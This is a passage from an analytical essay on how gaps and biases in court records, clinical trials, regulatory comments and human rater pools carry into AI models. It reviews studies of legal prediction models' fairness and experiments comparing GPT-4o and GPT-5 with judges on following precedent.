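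In contract and property law, the link to slavery is often harder to establish. Every US state has enacted a provision that lets a secured lender seize the property of a borrower in default without going to court, as long as the lender does not breach the peace. The wording of the provision gives no sign of a possible link to slavery. Lawyers defend it as an ancient common-law right, but Simard argues in a later article, *Slavery, Self-Help, and Secured Transactions*, that the early cases they rely on have little in common with modern repossession. The project planned to examine how slave cases influenced this area, according to *Changing the persistent legacy of slavery in the law* (Ward, 2024).

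When Simard published *Citing Slavery* in 2020, the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis did not flag slave cases as questionable precedent. Simard proposed that they should, and persuaded the student editors of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation guide, to require a label such as "enslaved party" or "enslaved person at issue" after the case name. Ziff points out that this rule is in the part of the guide for academic writing, so courts and practising lawyers don't have to follow it. The rule also covers only direct citations, so the label would appear next to *Dunbar* but not next to the Michigan case about the nails.

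The law professors Will Baude and Stephen Sachs opposed the rule in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook* (2020). They argued that many slave cases state ordinary law, such as which creditor gets paid first, and carry as much authority as any other case. They also predicted that some authors would avoid the label by citing a later case that repeats the same point. They are right that a reader cannot tell from a blanket label whether slavery affected a particular holding. But the label would have a practical advantage for a language model, because it puts the history right beside the citation, where next-word training can link the two. Courts need not use the label, so most of the examples will be in law reviews.

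### Trial volunteers and guideline panels

Most of the gaps in clinical guidelines begin in the trials, because a panel can only grade existing evidence, and the best of it usually comes from people whom researchers chose to enrol. Turner, Steinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials*, examined 20,692 trials and found that only 43% reported any data on race or ethnicity. Among those that did, the median share of participants was 80% White, 10% Black, 6% Hispanic and 1% Asian. Hispanic people were almost 19% of the US population in the 2020 census.

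Trials also tend to enrol people who are healthier than the average patient. Van Spall and colleagues (2007) reviewed 283 trials from leading medical journals and found that 81% excluded people with common medical conditions and 39% excluded older adults. These figures are old, but researchers still have reason to exclude such patients, since other illnesses and drugs make a trial's results harder to interpret. Researchers also routinely exclude pregnant women.

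A guideline that recommends a drug for "adults with high blood pressure" literally includes an 85-year-old with kidney disease, even if none of the trials admitted anyone like her. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, a panel can lower its certainty when trial participants differ from the patients the advice is for, so a careful guideline will show this difference. A model can pass on that warning only if its training text kept the grade and the explanation together with the recommendation. Panels can also build a mistaken view of a group into a formula, as with the race correction that laboratories long used to estimate kidney function.

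Guideline panels consist mostly of clinicians and researchers, many of whom have ties to industry. Neuman and colleagues (2011) found financial conflicts of interest among 52% of the 288 panel members behind 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. The same year, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that every panel include a current or former patient and a patient advocate. Patients can change a guideline even when the evidence stays the same, because they may weigh a side effect differently from the specialists who prescribe the drug.

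### Who comments on regulations

Writing a useful comment on a proposed regulation takes time and expertise. In the invented rule on reporting patient falls, the rural hospitals got a longer deadline because someone there read the proposal and commented on it, but a patient who fell last year probably never heard of the proposal.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined about 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters, but not other commenters. This may be partly because businesses send better technical evidence, which agencies are supposed to consider. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 federal standards on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%. Even before the agency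 published its proposals, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did.

A large number of comments can overstate how many people took part. The New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. A developer who trained a model on that docket as a sample of public opinion would mostly be training it on form letters submitted under stolen or invented names.

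### Who the raters are

Developers sometimes hire very few raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's feedback data at the time.

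Commercial developers now publish little about their raters. AI models supply some of the feedback, but this does not solve the problem of who is missing, because the models' preferences come from their training and from the people who wrote their instructions.

The composition of the rater pool matters because groups of raters disagree. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold and rate conversations with 21 language models. The models' ranking changed with where the raters lived. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Recruiting more varied raters is therefore not enough, because raters can't show that they hold a different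 outlook when both answers on the screen express the same one.

A reward model learns the wrong scores when a group of users is missing from its raters. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's users are over 65, and that 90% of them prefer a plain answer to a chatty one, compared with 35% of younger users. Raters with the same age mix would choose the plain answer 51.5% of the time, and a reward model that fitted their choices exactly would score it higher by log(0.515/0.485), or 0.06. If only 5% of the raters are over 65, they choose the plain answer 37.75% of the time, and the model scores it 0.50 lower than the chatty one. Training then makes the chatbot chattier for everyone. Every rater answered honestly, and nothing in the comparisons shows that older users were underrepresented.

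### Old gaps and new ones

The gaps in institutional text are often much older than those in ratings, and precedent can preserve them. The Maryland court decided the Townshend case in 1848, and in 2007 another court in the state cited it and applied its rule, even while remarking in a footnote on how much society had changed. A rater pool may be only a few months old, and its influence fades if the developer stops using its data, though it can last longer if one model's answers help train the next.

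Outsiders can usually investigate the gaps in an institution's records by reading them. Simard's team could look up each case and see who was being sold, because courts publish their opinions. Comment dockets are also open, and many clinical trials report who took part. Disputes that never reached a court are much harder to count, and researchers need surveys to find them. The developer of a reward model may know exactly who the raters were, but everyone else has to guess. The standard loss for training the model does not use the raters' identities, so nobody can recover them from the finished model.

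Ratings are much easier to repair than medical evidence or court records. A developer who finds too few older people in the rater pool can recruit more within weeks, or give more weight to the ones already there. This takes money and a decision about how much each group's preferences should count, but no court or legislature has to agree. A developer can also leave the pool unbalanced indefinitely, and the people missing from it have no court or agency where they can object. A gap in medical evidence may take years of new trials to fill. No new data can fill the gap in the oldest court records, because nobody can ask the patient in *Dunbar* whether the doctor's visit was necessary. Judges can stop relying on such cases, and developers can attach the missing history to them, but somebody first has to identify them one by one.

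## What do models trained on court decisions reproduce?

Even with a complete archive, a model would learn how individual judges tend to rule as well as the law. Suppose a housing tribunal has two judges who hear the same kinds of deposit dispute in equal numbers. Tenants win 90% of the time before Judge Adams and 60% before Judge Baker. A developer trains a model to predict the rulings, using the same logarithmic loss as in next-word training. If the model ignores which judge is hearing the case, its best prediction is a 75% chance for every tenant, which gives an average loss of 0.56. If it uses the judge's name, it can predict 90% and 60%, which lowers the average loss to 0.50. Training therefore favours a model that uses the judge's name.

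The training loss does not distinguish lawful patterns from unlawful ones. It would fall in the same way if the model learned that tenants win more often when the landlord has no excuse, or that tenants with foreign names lose more often. Removing the names may not help much, because a courtroom number or a judge's favourite phrase can stand in for them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, notes that risk-assessment tools in criminal justice leave out race but typically include age, which correlates with race in US criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger.

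A model can also exaggerate a pattern. Suppose judges grant bail to 55% of one group and 45% of another, and the model has no other useful information. Its probabilities will match those rates, but if a court asks it for the more likely ruling in each case, it will recommend bail for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

### Word associations in case law

Some of the earliest work looked for these patterns in the vocabulary of opinions. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) analysed 6.7 million documents from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project. The standard method gives each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The researcher then chooses words for a theme, such as "salary" and "office" for employment, and checks whether their vectors are closer on average to those of male or female words.

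The standard method gave inconsistent results. Using word lists from two influential papers, Baker Gillis found that employment leaned towards men by 0.03. This is well within the noise, since the lean of common words in this corpus has a standard deviation of 0.07. With only part of the word list, employment leaned towards women by 0.013.

Baker Gillis then drew new lists from the corpus, starting with the 250 words most typical of sentences about men and the 250 most typical of sentences about women. With these lists, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22. Part of this result follows from the method, which picks words that judges use more about one sex and then measures whether they are associated with that sex. The word counts are more informative. All the employment words came from the male half and all the family words from the female half. Apart from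 pronouns and legal terms, the word most typical of sentences about men was "office", and for women it was "husband". One cluster of words from the female half included "unchaste", "lewd" and "seduced".

These associations may reflect judges' attitudes or who came to court and why. Baker Gillis found that the bias shrank over the last century at about the same rate as women entered the workforce, which suggests that who came to court and why explains much of the bias. A model trained on the opinions would learn the associations either way.

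In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) measured how much gender-stereotyped language each US appeals judge used in opinions. Judges who used more of it voted more conservatively in gender-related cases. They were also more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if a woman had made it. A judge's attitudes could explain both the language and the votes, so the language need not have caused the votes. But the opinions contain both the wording and the result, so a model trained on them can learn to predict one from the other.

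Counting how often words appear with each outcome can mislead, as a study of Swiss judgments shows. In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024) translated words for social groups that experts had marked as "dispreferred" and searched for them in a dataset of 85,274 cases. In the training portion, the court dismissed the appeal in 76.2% of all cases, compared with 79.7% of cases containing the French word *victime* ("victim") and 79.6% of those containing the German *Opfer*. Some words were instead associated with successful appeals. Appeals succeeded in 43.8% of cases containing *Hausfrau* ("housewife"), against 23.8% overall.

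The first result may not reflect hostility to victims, because the person appealing in a criminal case is often the one convicted, and a dismissal may be what the victim wanted. *Hausfrau* occurred only 144 times, and may be common in a type of appeal that succeeds more often, such as certain disputes over disability benefits. The word list also has problems, such as translating "entitled" into French as *intitulé*, which refers to the title of a document. A model could still use any of these words, including the mistranslated one, to predict an appeal's outcome.

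### Bail predictions and demographic parity

Researchers who test the predictions themselves often use demographic parity. A model satisfies it if the probability of a given prediction is the same for every group:

P(model predicts bail | group A) = P(model predicts bail | group B)

The parity gap is the difference between the rates at which a model predicts bail for two groups. If it predicts bail for 65% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

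Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, reported a gap of 0.237 between inputs associated with Hindus and with Muslims. They trained a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of tests to its input, on a sample of 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from Uttar Pradesh. Judges had denied bail in 64% of them. The tree's only inputs for each case were five keywords from the facts and arguments and two crime categories that another model had assigned.

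The researchers then replaced Hindu names with Muslim ones, and the reverse, and measured how much the predicted probability of denial changed. The change was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry cases, but only 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs. The favoured group also varied. In murder cases where the tree predicted denial, a Hindu name was more likely than a Muslim one to change the prediction to bail. In dowry cases where it predicted bail, a Hindu name was more likely to change the prediction to denial. These last two comparisons are based on only a handful of cases.

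A gap like this can come from biased judges, but it can also come from case mix, meaning that the groups face different charges. Here are two invented courts, each with 100 applicants from each group:

| | Bail granted, Hindu names | Bail granted, Muslim names |
|---|---|---|
| Court A, minor charges | 56 of 70 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Court A, serious charges | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
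| Court A, all cases | 65 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Court B, minor charges | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Court B, serious charges | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Court B, all cases | 65 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The parity gap is 0.15 in both courts, but the judges in Court A treat people on similar charges the same way, while those in Court B favour Hindu applicants at both levels of seriousness.

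Swapping the names while keeping the rest of the case the same solves this problem only if the model's input includes everything important about the case. Suppose a developer trains a model on Court A's decisions but leaves out how serious the charges are. The name is then the best available clue to the charge. The model predicts bail with a probability of 65% for a Hindu name and 50% for a Muslim one, so swapping the names changes its prediction by 15 percentage points. The model discriminates by name, although the judges in its training data did not. For example, a Muslim applicant on a minor charge had an 80% chance of bail before those judges, but the model predicts 50%.

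The Hindi tree was vulnerable to this error. In one example from Girhepuje and colleagues, a case's keywords include "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals", but its assigned categories are "murder" and "riots". With inputs this crude, a name could easily carry information about the charge. The researchers warn that their result does not show bias in the Indian judiciary, and suggest that the tree may have been skewed because most of the people in its training cases were Hindu.

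*In-group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, which Ash, Asher and colleagues first released in 2021, is a much larger study of the judges themselves. It covers more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could test whether defendants did better before a judge of their own religion or gender. The average effect was very close to zero, although they found limited bias in some settings where identity was especially salient. Girhepuje and colleagues cite this study as evidence that in-group bias exists, which gives the wrong impression of its main result.

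The two findings are compatible. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh towards Muslim defendants, the larger study would find no in-group bias, but a model would still learn the harshness. The police may also have treated the two groups of defendants differently before a judge was involved. But the tree had little information about each case, so crude inputs are at least as likely as prejudiced judges to explain the 0.237 gap.

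### Human rights cases and criminal dockets

Another common measure, equalized odds, compares the model's error rates between groups among cases with the same outcome. This accounts for some differences in case mix, but it treats the past rulings as correct. A model that copied every decision in Court B would make no errors, so its equalized-odds gap would be zero even though it reproduced all of that court's favouritism.

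El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, applied both measures to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LegalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, to predict the human-rights violations listed for each case. On 1,000 test cases, the average parity gap was 0.149 for gender and 0.119 for ethnicity. The equalized-odds gaps were larger, at 0.216 and 0.185.

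The gender figure is weak evidence of how the model treats women. The dataset does not record gender, so the researchers sorted cases by whether they contained any of 40 gender keywords, which put 931 cases in one group and 69 in the other. The ethnicity groups were more usable, with 136 cases that mentioned terms such as "Roma", "Chechen" or "refugee" and 864 that did not. But many of the court's Chechen cases concern killings and disappearances, so an accurate model should predict violations of the right to life more often in those cases.

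El Kacemi and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by changing the model's word associations. They added a training penalty based on pairs of opposite words for warmth and competence, the two dimensions on which people stereotype groups, according to one psychological theory. The gaps barely changed, ending at 0.156 and 0.117. A more conventional version with pairs such as "man" and "woman" did no better. Attempts to remove biased word associations like those Baker Gillis measured may therefore leave a model's predictions unchanged.

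Race had a smaller effect in a model of American criminal cases. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 2,533 cases from one mid-sized city. The model predicted the outcome of the next hearing from 20 possibilities, such as a bond, a guilty plea or a jail sentence. Its F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for guesses based on how common each outcome was.

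Rosen and Culotta then changed one detail of each case at a time. The predicted probabilities shifted by an average of 0.0032 when they changed the number of prior cases, 0.0017 when they changed the defendant's age, and 0.0009 when they changed race. Removing all the demographic details lowered the F1 score by only 0.003. But the model predicted that Black defendants were more likely to need a public defender and to have a judge find probable cause (enough evidence for the case to continue).

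This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because the test changes the race field but not the criminal record. If police arrest Black residents more readily, some of the effect of race reaches the model through the number of prior cases, which had the largest influence. The clerks' notes, the most useful input, may contain further clues to race. Rosen and Culotta also note that they did not compare error rates between racial groups.

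The model was useful for finding cases where the court departed from its usual practice. In one domestic abuse case, it gave a 99.5% probability that the judge would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the judge issued no such order. According to the clerk's note, nobody had given the court the victim's details. The court's usual practice was a better guide to what should have happened in this case than the judge's decision.

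### The identity of the judge

Gaps like the one between Judge Adams and Judge Baker exist in real courts, most famously in US asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that asylum grant rates ranged from 9% to 81% among 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) reported about 80% accuracy in predicting the final result when a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) identified the political climate and differences between judges as the main extraneous influences on decisions.

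Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, found a similar pattern in Canada when they applied three common machine-learning methods to about 59,000 refugee decisions. Their predictive models often relied more on context and procedure, including who decided the case, than on the legal grounds of the claim. The three methods also gave conflicting signals about fairness. The researchers argue that a disparity alone does not show unfairness, because refugee decisions are supposed to depend on the details of each person's story. A dataset that records nationality but not whether the applicant's testimony was convincing can make nationality look more important than it was to the judge.

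Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The law in this area lists factors to consider but does not rank them. Zambrano trained 13 specialist models, each on one judge's rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best specialist reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, despite having far fewer training examples. The specialists did less well on other judges' cases.

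These results probably overstate the effect of the judge's personality. The 92.85% is the best of 13 scores. Most of the judges sat in a single city, so a specialist model could also learn local habits and the kinds of families that live there. Each sibling's case also counts as a separate ruling, so each judge's few hundred examples are less varied than they seem.

A study from Texas comes closer to a fair comparison. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. They looked for decisions that no good, simple model of a magistrate could explain. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. In a sample of files they read, they traced every such decision to an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but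 the database lacked. Small decision trees matched 75% to 100% of the remaining decisions. Always predicting refusal would also do well, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

The trees differed a lot between magistrates. Age mattered to most magistrates, but two disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, and different magistrates about 55% of the time. The 55% figure is hard to apply to ordinary cases because the matched cases were probably more evenly split between refusals and approvals than the usual caseload. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of requests at random would agree 71% of the time. The difference between 76% and 55% is still good evidence that magistrates apply different rules.

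Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, dispute the bleakest accounts of the asylum courts. They point out that grant rates do not show how often judges agree, because two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree on every case or on none. Researchers also have to compare judges who could have received the same case. Auerbach and Sobel therefore took applications filed between 2007 and 2014 and paired the assigned judge with another sitting in the same court on the same day. They then estimated what each would have decided, given the applicant's nationality, language and other recorded details.

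No two judges decided the same case, so the data alone can only show that two judges would agree between 63% and 88% of the time, on average across the 16 largest courts. The preferred estimate is 78%. It assumes that the unrecorded evidence in a case pushes judges towards the same answer about as strongly as the recorded details do, which seems reasonable because the records contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. The average difference between judges' chances of granting asylum was about 6 percentage points in Los Angeles. In New York it was still 21 points, but six of the 20 busiest judges there were much more extreme than the rest.

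High agreement among judges can also mean that a court refuses asylum to almost everyone. Atlanta's judges granted it in 1.7% of these cases, so they agreed nearly all the time, and a model that always predicted failure would be right 98% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing judges with their colleagues cannot detect a bias they all share. A model trained on Atlanta's decisions would learn any such bias as readily as it learned the law.

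### From small predictors to general models

All of these trained predictors are small or narrow. Zambrano used a large model, Llama 3.3, but only to extract facts from the rulings before simpler models predicted the results. The findings are good evidence of what happens when a developer trains a system on past decisions as the correct answers. They are much weaker evidence about a general chatbot, because court opinions are a small share of its training text and it also goes through post-training.

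Direct tests of general models are harder to interpret. For *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, Deroy and Maity (2023) had GPT-3.5, now long out of date, summarise 100 UK Supreme Court judgments. Its summaries contained 6.3% as many female words as the originals, but only 5.2% to 5.4% as many male words, depending on the prompt. Both figures were 9.1% for summaries by human experts. The researchers found no strong evidence of racial bias, but this is a weak result because their Indian judgments contained only ten words from the list for white people and none from the list for Black people.

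In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several language models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked about hypothetical trials. The models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Only the dialect differed, so the bias is clear, but the models could have learned it from novels or social media as easily as from court records.

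None of these studies trained a current general model with and without court decisions, so it is unknown how much of the bias comes from court decisions. The small predictors suggest what to expect if a developer fine-tunes such a model on past rulings, because the loss would be the same as for Judge Adams and Judge Baker. A large model could read the whole file instead of five keywords and two crime categories, so it would have less need to use a name as a clue to the charge. It would also be better at recognising a judge from the style of the file, even with the judge's name removed. The developer could measure the model's reliance on names by swapping the parties' names in complete case files, and its recognition of judges by rewriting the files in a uniform style and testing whether its predictions still differ between judges.

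## Do language models follow precedent more strictly than judges?

Models trained to predict past rulings reproduced judges' habits, including some with no basis in law. General chatbots asked to decide a case from its file seem to behave differently. In two experiments, OpenAI models followed the stated law more closely than US federal judges did.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used to test federal judges in 2016. It comes from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and whoever decides it must affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. The file presents the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the ruling either fits precedent or conflicts with it. That makes four versions, and each judge saw only one. Two differences capture the results:

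precedent effect = P(affirm | ruling fits precedent) − P(affirm | ruling conflicts with precedent)

sympathy effect = the gap between P(affirm | sympathetic defendant) and P(affirm | unsympathetic defendant)

A strict formalist who thought the precedent settled the case would have a precedent effect of 1 and a sympathy effect of 0. GPT-4o tended toward this pattern, as did the 91 elite US law students who decided the same appeal in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

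| Who decided | Precedent effect | Sympathy effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | Large: affirmance rates differed by 45% |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detectable |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detectable |

The students also differed from the judges in how they consulted the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote, so they seem to have approached the whole task differently.

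Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither worked. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic details but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited. The post concludes that the formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture", but the failed prompts show only that these instructions could not override what GPT-4o had learned. Rosen and Culotta's study of criminal dockets also counts against blaming the architecture, because a transformer, the same basic architecture, learned one city's courtroom habits quite well.

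The results for judges are also less certain than the table suggests. With about 15 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on the sympathy effect is roughly 30 percentage points or more in either direction, and later experiments with more judges gave mixed results on sympathy. The finding that precedent had no detectable effect on judges is better established, because Spamann et al. also found no effect, even when they varied how strongly the precedent favoured the defendant.

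The precedent in the 2016 appeal was weak, and an experienced judge might reasonably give it little weight. If it deserved little weight, GPT-4o and the students gave it too much. Posner and Saran write in their introduction that GPT-4o followed the law "more accurately" than the judges, which assumes that the precedent should have decided the case.

### Which state's law applies to a car accident?

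In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a case with a clearer right answer. They gave GPT-5 the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The crash happens in one state, but the driver who caused it and the injured person both live in another, and a court in a third state has to choose which of the two states' laws to apply. The choice matters because only one of those two states caps damages.

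Klerman and Spamann varied whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident was in Kansas and the parties' shared home in Nebraska or the reverse, and which side was more sympathetic. Wyoming follows an old rule and applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under this standard, courts usually apply the law of the parties' home state to questions such as a damages cap, so the two approaches lead to opposite results here.

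GPT-5 followed the law every time in both courts, while about 32 of the 61 judges (52%) did. Judges complied more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann before them, counted any departure from the law as an error. They concede that this may be unfair to judges applying the standard, who are supposed to have some discretion.

With only two possible answers, the 52% looks like guessing, but it could also come from consistent habits. A judge who always refused to apply the cap would be right in half of the versions. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, because that is correct in Wyoming but wrong in South Dakota. There is some evidence of both habits. Klerman and Spamann reported in 2021 that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary,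 they add that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the old rule. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs.

The 100% result shows that GPT-5 can apply both tests correctly, which is impressive. It is weaker evidence that AI models as a group agree with each other more than judges do, because the 61 judges are separate decision-makers, while repeated runs of GPT-5 are closer to asking one judge the same question many times.

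A consistent model can also look accurate when it is scored against the judges' average. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences and reported that every model deviated less from the judges' mean sentence than the judges did. Suppose three judges would give 2, 4 and 9 years. Their mean is 5, and they miss it by 2.7 years on average. A model that always answers "6 years" misses it by 1. If all three judges were too harsh, the model would be too harsh as well, but it would still score better than they did.

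### When there is no clear rule to follow

Both experiments supplied the governing law, so neither tested whether a model would notice that a case had been overruled. They also tested a minimal kind of formalism. According to Pojanowski's *Faces of Formalism* (2026), formalists agree on little except that legal interpretation should direct decisions and limit the role of judges' own views of what the law ought to be. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. The majority and the dissenters all claimed to be following the text, so an instruction to be formalist would not have told a model which side to take.

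In such cases a judge has to weigh the two sides' arguments, and a model might give too much weight to how well each side argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests this with 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some language models act as advocates and write arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models act as judges, who read a summary of the facts and a selection of the arguments, then choose a winner. The study measures how often the decision changes when one side gets a better or worse advocate. It does not score decisions as right or wrong, because at least one real judge disagreed with the majority in every case.

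A judge must be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if they cannot change their mind. But a judge who is too easily persuaded would favour whoever can afford the better advocate. If the tenant in the deposit case wrote her own argument and the landlord's company hired a specialist, a very persuadable model might rule for the landlord on the same facts. Suttle and Lillis also vary the order of the arguments and separate legal content from rhetorical style. They report significant differences between hearing one advocate and hearing two opposed ones, so tests in which a single speaker tries to persuade a model are a poor guide to how it would handle a court case.

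GPT-4o's strong response to precedent might be a form of persuadability. GPT-4o followed the precedent in its file, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash followed altered EU acts in the study by Molfetta and colleagues. To distinguish respect for law from deference to the prompt, researchers could include a precedent that a competent lawyer would reject, such as one from a court with no authority over the case, and check whether the model ignores it, as a formalist should.

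### The critique by Pruss and Allen

Some judges already use chatbots for the narrower task of finding a word's ordinary meaning. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, one US appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope a model trained on vast amounts of everyday writing can replace the judge's intuition with evidence.

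Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge who asks a language model what a word means still exercises discretion, for example in choosing which word to ask about and how to phrase the question. Whether a trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy also depends partly on what the policy ought to cover, which is a value judgment. Even a perfect measure of how people use a word would have no democratic authority, because the people who wrote the training text never voted on the law.

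An experimental study supports the first point. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that changing the format of a question could change a model's interpretation of a legal text. This fits with GPT-5's perfect score, because Klerman and Spamann had already made the hard discretionary choices before the model saw the file, by setting the format and framing the question as a choice between two states.

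Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that fluent text is not enough to make an interpretation legitimate, and that no experiment can show a model's interpretation to be correct because nobody has an independent record of what a legal text means. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) avoided this problem for contracts by hiding a term the parties had agreed on and asking models, experienced lawyers and lay people to predict it from the rest of the contract. Models were right 88% of the time, lawyers 59%, and lay people about half the time. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time.

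The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about deals and one third to the wording of the contract. A court that relied on such a model would therefore tend to get ordinary bargains right but would sometimes replace an unusual term with the market's standard one. The experiment rebuts the claim that nothing can be checked, but not Pruss and Allen's argument, because knowing what two companies agreed is different from having the authority to decide what a statute covers.

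### Where the formalism might come from

Eric Posner's own explanation, given in an April 2026 lecture, is that AI learns the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions present the result as following from the rules, and Posner said that a model trained on them has no access to what really moved the judge, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because next-word training can teach a model which defendants tend to win even if no opinion gives the real reason. Yet GPT-4o showed no sign of favouring sympathetic defendants. Sympathy may have little effect in published appeals, or judges may leave the sympathetic details out of their opinions. GPT-4o may also have learned the pattern before post-training suppressed it.

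Post-training is a plausible cause. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and to avoid treating people differently on irrelevant grounds, and either habit would look like formalism in the war-crimes appeal. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that different models apply competing philosophies of contract. The large developers probably train on much the same public legal text, so differences between their models may well come from post-training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the developers do not publish their training data.

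The form of the test could also matter. A tidy file with two possible answers resembles a law school exam, which rewards students for applying the rule and ignoring distractions. Many study guides and model answers on the web teach the same approach. The judges had the same file, so its form alone can't explain the gap, but it may have led the students and GPT-4o to use exam technique. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the experiments. Both studies of judges had been public for years before Posner and Saran's tests, and they make clear that the defendant's character is supposed to be irrelevant.

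An experiment could separate these causes. It would need a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would make two copies of the version from before post-training. They would continue next-word training with court opinions for one copy and, for the other, an equal amount of text that reports disputes and results without judges' reasons, such as dockets. They would then post-train each copy in two ways, with and without examples that reward rule-following. Every version would decide newly written appeals, presented both as short exam questions and as long, untidy case files. Versions without post-training may not follow instructions, but researchers can give them an unfinished judgment and compare their probabilities for "affirmed" and "reversed".

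| Cause of the formalism | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Opinions that present results as compelled by law | Copies trained on opinions, even before post-training |
| Post-training that rewards rule-following | Copies with that post-training, whichever text they read |
| Form of the test | Every copy on the exam questions, with less on the long files |

The causes might combine if, for instance, post-training brings out formalism only in the copy trained on the opinions. The design would show this because it tests each of the two texts with each kind of post-training. Nobody seems to have run the experiment, so the link between court opinions and GPT-4o's formalism remains a reasonable guess.

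### Were the judges wrong?

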